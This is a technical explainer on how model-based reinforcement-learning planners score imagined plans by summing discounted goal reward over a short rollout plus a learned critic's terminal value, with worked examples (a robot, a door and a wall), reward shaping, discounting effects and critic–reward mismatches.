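# Ranking simulated plans by goal reward and a learned value at the planning horizon: how the score is specified and where it misleads

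## How a planner scores an imagined plan

In model-based planning, a program uses a model of its surroundings to predict where several courses of action would lead, gives each predicted future a numerical score, and acts on the course with the highest score. Chess programs have worked this way since the late 1940s, and controllers in chemical plants since the 1970s. Newer systems, mostly in robotics and games, learn nearly all of this from data, including the model that makes the predictions and the function that scores them.

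A plan's score normally combines the reward the program expects to collect during the few steps it simulates with a learned estimate of the reward that comes after them. The program chooses between plans by score alone, so it carries out a worse plan if that plan scores higher. Explaining how this can happen requires the scoring formula and a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards.

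### States, actions and rewards

An agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment. At each time step the environment is in a state, written s, which contains everything relevant to what happens next. For a robot in a building, the state might be its position, its speed and whether the door is open. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action.

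A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Applying it repeatedly, each time to its last prediction and a new action, produces a chain of imagined states called a rollout. A hat marks an imagined state, so ŝ_3 is the state the model predicts three steps from now. A candidate plan is a sequence of actions that the agent simulates and scores before it commits to any of them. Few agents observe the true state. A robot, for example, receives camera images and joint readings, and an encoder, usually a neural network, turns these into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers that the world model uses to represent the situation. The simulation then runs entirely on these vectors, so the agent doesn't need to generate images of future states.

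Goal reward is a number r(g, s) that measures how well state s serves goal g. It can be dense, arriving at nearly every step, or sparse. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives game scores as an example of dense reward and curing a disease as an example of sparse reward.

Later reward is discounted: it is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return is the discounted sum of all reward from now on. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead reward still matters. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 333 at γ = 0.997.

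The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from that state onward. This return depends on what the agent does next, so each policy π has its own value function, V^π. The optimal value, V*, is the highest value any policy can achieve. Except in small or specially structured problems, agents can't compute V* exactly, so they use a value estimate learned from experience, called the critic. The critic is usually paired with an actor, a learned policy that proposes actions, and is usually trained to estimate the value of the actor's behaviour rather than V*.

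The planning horizon H is the number of steps the agent simulates before relying on the critic's value estimate. It is not directly tied to the effective horizon, so an agent can give weight to reward hundreds of steps away while simulating only three steps. Replanning means executing only the first action or actions of the chosen plan, observing the result, and planning again from there.

### The formula

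For a candidate plan a_0, …, a_{H−1} that starts in the current state ŝ_0, the score is

score = Σ_{k=0}^{H−1} γ^k r(g, ŝ_k) + γ^H V(ŝ_H)

or, written out for H = 3,

score = r(g, ŝ_0) + γ r(g, ŝ_1) + γ² r(g, ŝ_2) + γ³ V(ŝ_3).

The reward terms are the rewards from the rollout, and the final term is the terminal value. V(ŝ_3) estimates the return from step 3 onward, discounted to step 3, and the factor γ³ discounts it to the present. If the world model gives probabilities for several next states instead of predicting one, the planner averages the score over the possible rollouts.

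Leaving out the terminal value is equivalent to using a critic that returns zero everywhere, so the planner is not neutral about the distant future. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) treats the planner without a critic as this special case.

The critic accounts for more of the score than its single term suggests. Over an infinite future, the steps from H onward hold a fraction γ^H of the total discount weight, which is 73 percent at γ = 0.9 and H = 3. The reward r(g, ŝ_0) also cannot change the ranking, because ŝ_0 is the present state and is the same for every plan. At H = 1 this is the only reward term, so the critic alone determines the ranking.

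Xing and colleagues derive the same expression in five equations. They start with an agent in a "universe" that returns a next state for each state and action, and define the value function as the expected discounted goal reward when a given policy acts in that universe. The optimal agent is the policy with the highest value. It follows a decision rule in which it chooses the action sequence up to some time T with the largest expected sum of discounted goal reward before T plus discounted value at T. An agent can apply this rule directly only if it has access to the true state and the true universe, which a Go or chess program has but an agent landing on Mars lacks. The last equation therefore replaces the true state with a belief state, which an encoder estimates from observations, and the universe with a world model.

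Because of that substitution, the value function in the last equation is also a value inside the world model, so the rule selects the agent that is best if the model is right, and that agent may perform poorly in reality. Xing and colleagues write the discount as a general sequence γ_k that decays to zero. If k counts from one fixed starting time, the value at T already contains its discount, and the factor γ_T applies it a second time. Counting steps from the state under evaluation, with γ_k = γ^k, avoids this and gives the formula above. Their "Critic" is any external function that evaluates a simulated outcome against the goal, which is broader than the usual sense of a learned value estimate.

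### Why the horizon would not matter if the parts were perfect

It is natural to suppose that a planner which simulates more steps makes better decisions. With perfect parts it does not. The reason is the Bellman equation, which relates the optimal value of a state to that of its successors. In a deterministic world, where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, it reads

V*(s) = r(g, s) + γ max_a V*(f(s, a)).

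The best return from here is the reward here plus the discounted best return from the best next state.

Suppose the world model equals f and the critic equals V*. Apart from the common factor γ^{H−1}, the score of any H-step plan ends with r(g, s_{H−1}) + γ V*(s_H). By the Bellman equation, this sum is at most V*(s_{H−1}), with equality exactly when the plan's last action is optimal. Replacing the sum with V*(s_{H−1}) never lowers the score, and it gives the score of the same plan without its last step. Repeating this until only V*(s_0) remains shows that no plan of any length can score more than V*(s_0), and that a plan reaches this maximum exactly when every action in it is optimal. The best plans at H = 1 and H = 50 therefore have equal scores, and both begin with an optimal action.

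Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) state this more generally in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*. Planning h steps ahead on a value function v gives the same first action as planning one step ahead on v after h − 1 applications of the Bellman equation. Applying the equation to V* leaves it unchanged, so every horizon gives the same first action. Their version also covers random environments, but there the planner must choose rules that react to each state as it comes up, not a fixed list of actions. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that a fixed list loses nothing when the dynamics are deterministic. When they are random, a fixed list can do worse. For example, if a door is open on half of all days and a robot can see it only from the corridor, a fixed list commits the robot to a route before it sees the door, whereas a rule lets it choose after looking.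 The decision rule of Xing and colleagues has the same limitation because it optimises over action sequences. It is exactly optimal if the environment is deterministic and the value function it uses is the optimal one.

The horizon therefore matters only because the world model and critic are imperfect. Even a critic with no estimation error normally gives the value of the actor's policy, which is not optimal. Efroni and colleagues prove that a multi-step planner using the exact value of some policy still does at least as well as that policy from every state, and strictly better from some state unless the policy was already optimal. This guarantee is lost when the model and critic are learned. Each additional simulated step makes the score depend less on the critic and more on the world model, so whether it helps depends on which of the two is less accurate.

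### A robot, a door and a wall

The score can go wrong, as in this example. A robot is 12 steps from its goal by the only route, which leads through a door. The straight-line distance is only 7 steps, but a wall blocks the way. The reward r is −1 in every state until the robot reaches the goal, and 0 from then on. Let γ = 0.9 and H = 3. The true value of a state n steps from the goal by the shortest walkable route is −(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(n−1)), which equals −10 × (1 − 0.9^n).

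The robot compares two plans. The door plan takes 3 steps along the route and leaves 9 to walk, but increases the robot's straight-line distance from the goal from 7 steps to 8. The wall plan heads directly at the goal and ends at the wall, 4 steps from the goal in a straight line, with 15 steps left to walk.

| | Door plan | Wall plan |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left on foot | 9 | 15 |
| Steps left in a straight line | 8 | 4 |
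| Reward over the rollout (score with no critic) | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Terminal value, exact critic | −4.47 | −5.79 |
| **Score, exact critic** | **−7.18** | **−8.50** |
| Terminal value, straight-line critic | −4.15 | −2.51 |
| **Score, straight-line critic** | **−6.86** | **−5.22** |

With an exact critic, the door plan scores higher, and its score of −7.18 is also the optimal value of the starting state, as the Bellman equation requires. Without a critic, the plans tie at −2.71 because neither reaches the goal within three steps and both incur the same step penalties, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. It would have to simulate 13 steps before the reward terms alone favored the door.

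The straight-line critic computes value from the straight-line distance to the goal. It overestimates the value at the end of both plans, by 0.43 for the door plan and by 4.50 for the wall plan. The difference reverses their ranking, so the robot walks to the wall. The world model doesn't cause this error, since it predicts every step of both plans correctly. Replanning at the wall doesn't help, because every route back to the door first increases the straight-line distance, and a three-step plan ends before the benefit appears.

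Many current planners use distance to the goal as their critic. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the encoder turns a picture of the goal into a latent state and the planner ranks candidates only by the squared distance between that state and the last imagined one. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) likewise scores a plan by a cost on its final latent state. These planners drop the reward terms and use a distance in place of the value. Applied to the robot's own position and goal, such a score would compare 8 with 4 and choose the plan that leads to the wall. Distance between latent states need not match distance in space, and a good encoder might place the two sides of a wall far apart, but the score itself does not ensure this.

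Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much the fault lowers a planner's success rate on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner simulates five steps and scores a plan by how close its states come to a target. To rule out prediction error, they replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects to the target. The planner succeeded in 92 percent of cases when the target was five steps ahead, but in 41 percent when it was twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40 percent of cases at twenty steps, so better prediction would have raised the success rate by almost nothing.

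Alrasheed and colleagues give two reasons for this result. First, a gripper often has to move further from the target to get into position for a grasp, as in the door plan. Second, good and bad plans often end up about equally far from a distant target, so the score barely separates them. They conclude that short rollouts need either nearer targets or a score that measures progress instead of closeness. An accurate critic would provide such a score. However, their experiment did not include a learned critic, so it is evidence against using distance as a substitute for value but does not show how well a trained critic would do on the same tasks.

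### Where the score comes from

In 1948 Alan Turing and David Champernowne devised a chess program that considered each move and each reply, followed some lines of play further, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that led to the highest score. The function that assigns these scores is called the evaluation function. Like the critic, it provides an estimate in place of the part of the game that the program has no time to search.

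Engineers reached the same design separately. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, dates it to the optimal control and operations research of the 1960s and 1970s, and to the chemical process control of the same period, which gave it the name model predictive control, or MPC. An MPC controller minimises cost where a reinforcement learner maximises reward, and it usually does without a discount. Otherwise the procedure is the same. The controller optimises over a few steps plus an approximate terminal cost for the rest, then applies the first control and discards the others. Bertsekas argues that the backgammon program TD-Gammon of the 1990s and DeepMind's AlphaZero of 2017 also have essentially this architecture. AlphaZero's network also outputs a policy that could pick moves by itself, but the program does not play those moves directly because the policy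 is too inaccurate without the lookahead.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of simulating ahead inside a model to two sources. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds, and Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

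AlphaZero had the rules of the game as its model. Later work replaced such given parts with learned ones, one after another. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (POLO) kept an accurate physical model and learned only the value function, which it used as the terminal reward. In one test, a simulated humanoid lying on the floor has to get up. A planner with a short horizon and no value function finds that sitting up quickly brings some reward, but it never finds the movements that lead from there to standing. With POLO, the humanoid stands up consistently, partly because of an exploration method that sends the agent towards states where several value estimates disagree.

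MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans without being given the rules. Its network predicts reward, value and policy from a hidden state that need not resemble the real one. MuZero searches a tree of possible futures and scores each simulated line by adding the predicted rewards to the discounted value of the last state. Board games give no reward before the end, and MuZero does not discount in them, so the score there is just the predicted value of the last state. In Atari, where γ = 0.997, the score includes both the predicted rewards and the discounted value. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games.

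The best-known version for robots and other machines with continuous movements is TD-MPC. In *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) trained a latent world model, a reward predictor, a critic and an actor together. At each step, the planner samples action sequences, including some proposed by the actor, scores them, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. After several rounds of this, it executes a single action. For a running humanoid, Hansen and colleagues describe using short simulation to control the joints and the critic to guide the direction.

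TD-MPC's score differs from the formula above in two small ways. Its reward depends on the action as well as the state, so the reward at step 0 can differ between plans. Its critic is an action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, so the terminal term is γ^H Q(ŝ_H, a_H). Its successor, *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), keeps the same score. TD-MPC2 did well on 104 control tasks with a single set of settings, whereas learning systems commonly need tuning for each task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD-MPC2 as combining two lines of work: the planning comes from MPC with learned dynamics, and the idea of training a model on rewards and values rather than images comes from MuZero's line.

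### Planning while acting, and planning only in training

The Dreamer agents use this sum to train a policy rather than to choose between plans. In DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the actor chooses actions inside the world model for 16 steps, and the agent adds the predicted rewards to the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. It blends several such sums, which switch from predicted rewards to the critic's estimate at different steps. Training then makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without any lookahead. Its discount factor γ is 0.997, so about 95 percent of the discount weight lies beyond the 16 imagined steps.

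The planner generates new candidates at every step and immediately acts on whichever scores highest, so a single overrated state within reach can decide its next move. In a Dreamer-style agent, the same error affects the policy gradually, over many updates, and remains until further training removes it. The door-and-wall example describes the planner, but a policy trained on the straight-line critic could also learn to walk to the wall.

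Planners of the TD-MPC type are still widely used in robot control research. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the best model-based methods of the mid-2020s for tasks with continuous movements, but lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds its robot controller on TD-MPC's world model, reward model and actor, but uses a group of critics instead of one. *Valdi* (2026), a descendant of TD-MPC, returns from Q to a plain state value V, mainly to simplify the code. *VPFlow* (2026) learns to reach goals from a fixed dataset. Its plans were better when the world model was trained to predict value than when it was trained to predict its own next latent state, even though predicting the latent state gave lower prediction error. On one task with camera images, with latent-state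 prediction, the encoder settled on a latent state that was trivially easy to predict, and the agent never reached the goal.

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) also applies the rule to a reasoning agent, which proposes actions, predicts their consequences with a world model and selects the sequence with the most expected progress towards its goal. The paper states that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any existing policy gives a combined policy that is no worse than the original, and leaves the formal proof to a separate manuscript. This guarantee must also rest on an assumption about how the agent estimates value beyond the last simulated step. For example, the robot at the wall had a perfect world model, but a policy that simply followed the route through the door would have done better.

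## Turning a goal into a reward over imagined states

The robot at the door received a reward of −1 for every step before it arrived. Its designer could instead have rewarded it once on arrival, for every step it spent at the goal, or for getting nearer. These rewards favour different behaviour, and each needs a critic that estimates future reward on the same terms.

### What each reward asks for

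In the table, d is the number of steps to the goal by the shortest route.

| Goal reward | Value d steps away | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, once, on arrival | γ^d | Touching the goal early |
| −1 per step until arrival | −(1−γ^d)/(1−γ) | Touching the goal early |
| 1 for every step at the goal | γ^d/(1−γ), if the agent can stay | Reaching the goal and holding it |
| A measure of progress at every step | Depends on the measure | Getting nearer, preferably soon |
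| A score on the last imagined state only | None | Being near the goal at step H |

The first two are the usual ways to model a goal in planning, according to *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), which uses the step cost. Under both, the task ends on arrival and nothing afterwards affects the reward, so a drone that hits its landing pad at full speed and bounces off still counts as having reached the goal.

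If the drone should stay on the pad, the reward has to continue for as long as the drone is there. Suppose a fast plan reaches the pad at step 2 but bounces off and never returns, while a slower plan lands at step 4 and stays. At γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 on arrival gives the fast plan 0.81 and the slow one 0.66. A reward of 1 for every step on the pad gives them 0.81 and 6.56. *GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of this kind to learn to reach many goals from a fixed dataset. Its planner adds 1 for every imagined state within a set distance of the goal. It simulates a fixed number of steps and has no critic at the end, so candidates that never come within that distance all score zero.

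A measure of progress lets the planner compare plans that end well short of the goal. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn such a measure from a robot's recorded successes and failures. When the measure shows that progress has stalled, a planner briefly takes over and uses a world model to search for a correction. It scores each candidate plan by summing the measure over all its imagined states, a choice meant to favour sustained progress. The full system, of which the summed score is one part, raised the success rate on ten simulated kitchen tasks from 72.6 to 81.5 percent. However, summing also favours early progress over late progress. On a scale where 1 means finished, a plan whose three states measure 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 beats one with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, although the second ends much nearer to completion.

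A score on the final state has the opposite bias, since it ignores everything before step H. A plan that reaches the goal immediately and stays there scores the same as one that wanders and arrives on the last step. Latent world models typically score plans this way, as *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes. In *Traj-LeWM*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added a learned cost for the whole imagined path to a planner that scored only the final state, and its success rate rose by 3 to 14 percentage points on four simulated tasks. From controlled experiments, they attribute the gain to both the path cost and the better encoder that training with it produced.

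### Arrival rewards and step costs rank plans alike

With a single arrival reward of 1, the only nonzero term in the return comes at step d, so the value is γ^d. With a cost of 1 per step, the value is −(1−γ^d)/(1−γ), the general form of the formula for the robot at the door. Writing the second in terms of the first gives

V_cost = (V_arrival − 1)/(1−γ).

Subtracting 1 from every plan's value and dividing by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the plans. The same formula covers a plan that never reaches the goal, whose value is 0 before the change and −1/(1−γ) after it.

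If the arrival time D is a random number of steps, the two values are E[γ^D] and −(1−E[γ^D])/(1−γ), where E denotes the average over possible outcomes. Averaging preserves the linear relation between the values, so the rankings still agree. They also agree for a planner that stops at step H, provided it uses the critic that matches its reward.

The equivalence holds only when γ is below 1. As γ approaches 1, the best achievable value of E[γ^D] approaches the highest probability of ever arriving, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves, and the speed of arrival stops mattering. The step cost approaches the expected number of steps, which is infinite if there is any chance of getting stuck. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) points out that when every policy risks a dead end, they may all have infinite expected cost, so the cost can't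 rank them. One of its remedies is a finite penalty for dead ends. Another is to maximise the probability of arrival and use expected cost only to break ties. Discounting imposes a finite penalty automatically, since at γ = 0.9 never arriving has a discounted cost of exactly 10.

It also matters that every step costs the same. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, where the goal is at 5 and a step from position x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 15 without discounting. At γ = 0.9 it costs 11.43, while stepping against the end of the row at position 0 forever costs 10, so the optimal policy stays at 0. At γ = 0.95 walking costs 13.11 and staying costs 20, so the optimal policy walks to the goal. With equal step costs, staying can't be optimal,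 because arriving after any finite number of steps costs less than never arriving.

Two rewards that rank plans alike can differ in how easily a critic learns them. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares the gap in value between the best and second-best action in one environment at γ = 0.95. The gap is 0.0024 with the arrival reward and about 20 times larger, 0.0485, with the step cost, matching the factor of 1/(1−γ) in the formula above. An error of 0.01 in the estimated difference between two actions could therefore reverse the choice under the arrival reward but not under the step cost. The step cost loses this advantage if a critic's errors grow with the range of values it has to represent, because that range is also 20 times wider.

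The step cost also helps exploration. If an agent starts with every value at zero and is rewarded only on arrival, the time it takes to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states, because it has no guidance until it happens on the goal. With the step cost, the same agent needs at most a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

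### Discounting favours gambles on arrival time

Both rewards can favor a gamble over a certain plan that arrives sooner on average, which a designer may not want. Let γ = 0.9, and compare a plan that certainly arrives in 10 steps with one that has an even chance of arriving in 2 steps or in 30. The certain plan is worth 0.9^10 = 0.349. The gamble is worth (0.9² + 0.9^30)/2 = 0.426, so it scores higher, although its expected arrival time is 16 steps. With step costs, the gamble again scores higher, at −5.74 against −6.51 for the certain plan.

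This happens because further delay soon adds little to the total penalty. Arriving after 30 steps gives a penalty of 9.58, compared with 10 for never arriving. A plan with an even chance of arriving in 2 steps or never is worth 0.405 and also beats the certain plan. More generally, γ^t is a convex function of t, so its average over a random arrival time is at least its value at the average time. If two plans have the same expected arrival time, the certain one therefore never scores higher under discounting. When the gamble has the later expected time, the ranking depends on γ. In the example, it reverses at about γ = 0.93, and at γ = 0.99 the certain plan scores 0.904 and the gamble 0.860.

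Economists know the same property from studying payments with uncertain dates. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) notes that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk seeking about the date of a fixed prize. In its experiment, which used real incentives, almost all subjects violated this, but few always avoided the risk. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) cites the experiment's figures: over five choices, 12.4 percent of subjects always avoided the risky date and 2.9 percent always took it.

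For some tasks the gamble is the right choice. If the task has a 10 percent chance of being called off at each step, 0.9^d is exactly the probability of arriving in time. For a delivery robot with no such deadline, the designer can raise γ or penalize late arrival separately. Raising γ puts more of the discount weight beyond the planning horizon, so the score relies more on the critic.

### Shaping the reward with a potential

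Progress rewards can fail worse than this, especially if they reward steps forward without penalizing steps back. Suppose the robot starts 4 steps from the goal and gets a bonus of 1 for each step closer and another 1 on arrival. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal earns 3.44 for the steps and 0.66 for arriving, or 4.10 in total. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26, so the policy that maximizes this reward never reaches the goal.

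Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a bonus must take to avoid such failures. It starts from a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the robot loses reward when it steps back. Walking to the goal and pacing forever now both earn exactly 4 in discounted bonuses, so their ranking depends on the arrival reward. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this as the original motivation for the method.

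The general proof consists of writing out the sum. Over three steps the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + [γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)].

Everything cancels except γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0). Over H steps the same cancellation leaves

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that if Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as H grows without limit. That leaves −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every plan, so the optimal policies don't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

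A planner stops at step H, so the term γ^H Φ(s_H) stays in its score. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats this term as a bias when training uses a finite horizon. In a planner the term is useful because it has the form of a terminal value. With Φ = V, the shaped rewards add up to the planner's usual score minus V(s_0). In 2011 Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved this for every function that a planner might apply to its last state. They also proved that rewards in general can express more than a terminal value can. Two paths with the same first and last states, and the same original reward, get the same score under any potential, but an unrestricted reward can score them differently, as Huang and colleagues' path cost does.

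Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, used shaping this way to help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. Their agent moves around a grid with rocks of unknown quality. It receives a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid. With a short horizon and no shaping, it tends to leave at once for the certain 10. Shaping with a potential that ranks knowledge about the rocks above leaving raised the total reward considerably, not counting the shaping bonuses.

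A planner counts progress twice if it uses a shaped reward with a critic that learned from the unshaped one, because its score then ends in γ^H [V(s_H) + Φ(s_H)]. In the example with the door and the wall, the exact critic scored the door plan at −7.18 and the wall plan at −8.50. The straight-line distance to the goal is 7 at the start, 8 after the door plan and 4 after the wall plan. If the reward is shaped with Φ equal to minus this distance, the scores become −6.01 and −4.42, and the robot walks to the wall even though its critic and world model are perfect. The correct value function for the shaped reward is V − Φ. If the critic learns that instead, the two Φ terms at the horizon cancel, the scores become −0.18 and −1.50, and the planner chooses the door plan again.

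### What the sum and the critic must share

Double counting is one way the two quantities added in the score can be inconsistent. They often come from different pieces of code, but both must use the same reward scale, discount factor and starting step for discounting, and must treat what happens after arrival in the same way.

Scale is the easiest to get wrong, because training code often rescales rewards. Suppose the critic learns from rewards divided by 10 while the planner adds up the original ones. In discounted reward, a plan that gains 0.3 within the rollout and loses 2 after it then scores 0.1 instead of −1.7. Huang and colleagues combined an endpoint distance and a path cost, which had no natural unit in common. They multiplied the path cost by a factor that gives both terms the same interquartile range across the candidates. This makes the terms comparable in size, but someone still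 has to choose how heavily to weight the path cost, which isn't necessary when the critic is trained on the planner's own reward.

A mismatch in the discount factor has a similar effect. With a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, staying there forever has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the planner uses 0.9 and its critic learned with 0.99, the score can overweight rewards beyond the horizon by a factor of ten.

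Because r(g, s) depends only on the current state, it can't distinguish arriving at the goal from staying there. If r is 1 whenever the robot is at the goal, a plan earns that reward at every step the robot stays. To give the reward only once, the task must end on arrival or the state must record that the robot has already arrived. The critic must also avoid counting the arrival again. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, H = 3, and a plan reaches the goal at step 2. The arrival adds 0.81 to the score. If the critic then assigns a value of 1 to being at the goal at step 3, that adds another 0.73 after discounting, for a total of 1.54, even though a single arrival reward can contribute at most 1.

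Ending the task on arrival creates a different problem for progress rewards. If standing next to the goal earns 0.5 per step, staying there forever is worth 5 at γ = 0.9, so the robot does better by staying than by finishing for a reward of 1. Georgiev and colleagues analyse a third arrangement, in which the robot receives a bonus and returns to its starting point after each arrival, and the aim is to minimise average cost per step. The best policy for a single trip remains the best policy here only if the bonus lies within a certain range. If the bonus is too small, the robot may circle forever in a low-cost region. If it is too large, a shorter route with a higher cost can score better because the robot collects the bonus more often.

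The last convention concerns time. As mentioned earlier, the score of Xing and colleagues, which ends in γ_T V(s_T), discounts the future beyond the horizon twice if k counts from the moment the agent started. Their description of the discount as decaying with time suggests that reading. With γ_k = γ^k,

V(s_T) = γ^T r(g, s_T) + γ^(T+1) r(g, s_(T+1)) + …,

and multiplying by γ_T turns the weights into γ^(2T), γ^(2T+1) and so on. For a plan from time 0 to time 3 at γ = 0.9, the reward at step 3 gets a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.73.

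This error grows the longer the agent runs. At time 100, with T = 103, the first reward in the rollout has weight γ^100 and the first reward after the rollout has weight γ^206. Only the ratio of these weights affects the ranking, and it is γ^106, or about 0.000014, instead of γ^3, so the critic has almost no effect on the score. Counting k from the state under evaluation fixes this exactly only when the weights are powers of a single γ, because other decaying sequences don't satisfy γ_(H+j) = γ_H γ_j. For those sequences, the designer can keep absolute time and remove the factor γ_T.

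A related error shifts the reward by one step. Some definitions, including that of Sorg and colleagues, assign the reward to the transition between two states, not to a state. If the critic uses that convention while the sum runs over the states ŝ_0 to ŝ_(H−1), neither the critic nor the sum includes the reward for entering ŝ_H. With a single reward for arrival, a plan that reaches the goal at the horizon then scores zero, while one that stops a step short scores γ^H.

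### Rewards for states that never occur

The planner applies the reward to imagined states, some of which could never occur in reality. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at three targets. The reward is -1 for each shot, 10 for a hit, and 20 for a hit in the centre. The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of the current one. In one version of the game, the patch is too small to show the bullet underneath a target, so the model predicts the explosion incorrectly.

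The game never produces a malformed explosion, so no real data can determine the right reward for one. A hand-written reward function that checks for the correct explosion gives a malformed one zero. That function is accurate in every state the game can reach, but a planner using it gives plans no credit for hitting targets. For planning, the best prediction would be 20, the reward the real game would have given for the hit.

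Talvitie turns this into a measure called hallucinated reward error. The same actions run in the game and in the world model, side by side. At each step t, the measure compares the real reward in the real state s_t with the predicted reward R̂ in the imagined state z_t. Talvitie proves that

value error ≤ Σ_{t=1}^{T} γ^(t−1) E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|.

Here the value error is the average error in the return that the model predicts over T steps. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that actions don't react to the state. A candidate plan meets the second condition if it is a fixed list of actions. The bound has no separate term for errors in the imagined states, so a wrong image does no harm if its reward is right. The bound is also tighter than the usual one, which adds the reward error on real states to the error of the world model.

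The remedy is to train the reward model on imagined states, each labelled with the reward from the matching real step. In the version with the small patch, the training method that Talvitie extends failed with the hand-written reward and did poorly with a reward model trained only on real states. When the reward model was also trained on imagined states, the method did nearly as well as planning with a perfect world model. The test was small, and its planner followed each possible first action with random moves and used no critic.

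Recorded experience can supply the same labels without running the environment again. In MuZero's training, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the model predicts several steps ahead and is trained to match the true reward at each step. This training covers only recorded actions, and the reward model becomes specific to one world model's mistakes, so it needs retraining when the world model changes. Talvitie's bound also concerns the average over some set of action sequences, but a planner that searches for the highest score is likely to pick a sequence whose reward the model overestimates by more than average.

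A fixed threshold around the goal has the same weakness as the hand-written explosion test. If the world model's error is larger than the threshold, a plan that would reach the goal in reality can score zero, and a plan that would miss it can score as a success. Wang and colleagues train several world models and discard imagined trajectories when the models disagree strongly. This removes some of the false successes from their training data, but not those where all the models make the same mistake.

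## Training the critic that stands in for the rest of the future

The reward terms cover only the first H steps of a plan, so the critic estimates the value of what comes after. It learns to do this from sequences of states and rewards.

### Whose future the value describes

The critic could estimate the value of following the actor, the optimal policy or the planner itself, and the same two plans can rank differently depending on which value it estimates.

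Suppose one plan leaves the robot 5 steps from its goal, with a narrow gap in between, while another leaves it 9 steps away in an open corridor. Both plans collect the same reward during the rollout. From the first position, the actor handles the gap poorly and takes 14 steps to reach the goal, while the planner takes 6. From the corridor, both take 9. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

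| Whose value the critic estimates | At the gap | In the corridor | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's | −7.71 | −6.13 | Corridor |
| The optimal policy's | −4.10 | −6.13 | Gap |
| The planner's | −4.69 | −6.13 | Gap |

Because the agent replans as it goes, the planner will steer the robot through the gap, so the planner's value predicts what will happen. The optimal value leads to the same choice here. But if the planner also needed 14 steps at the gap, the robot would still go there under the optimal value, even though the corridor would be quicker.

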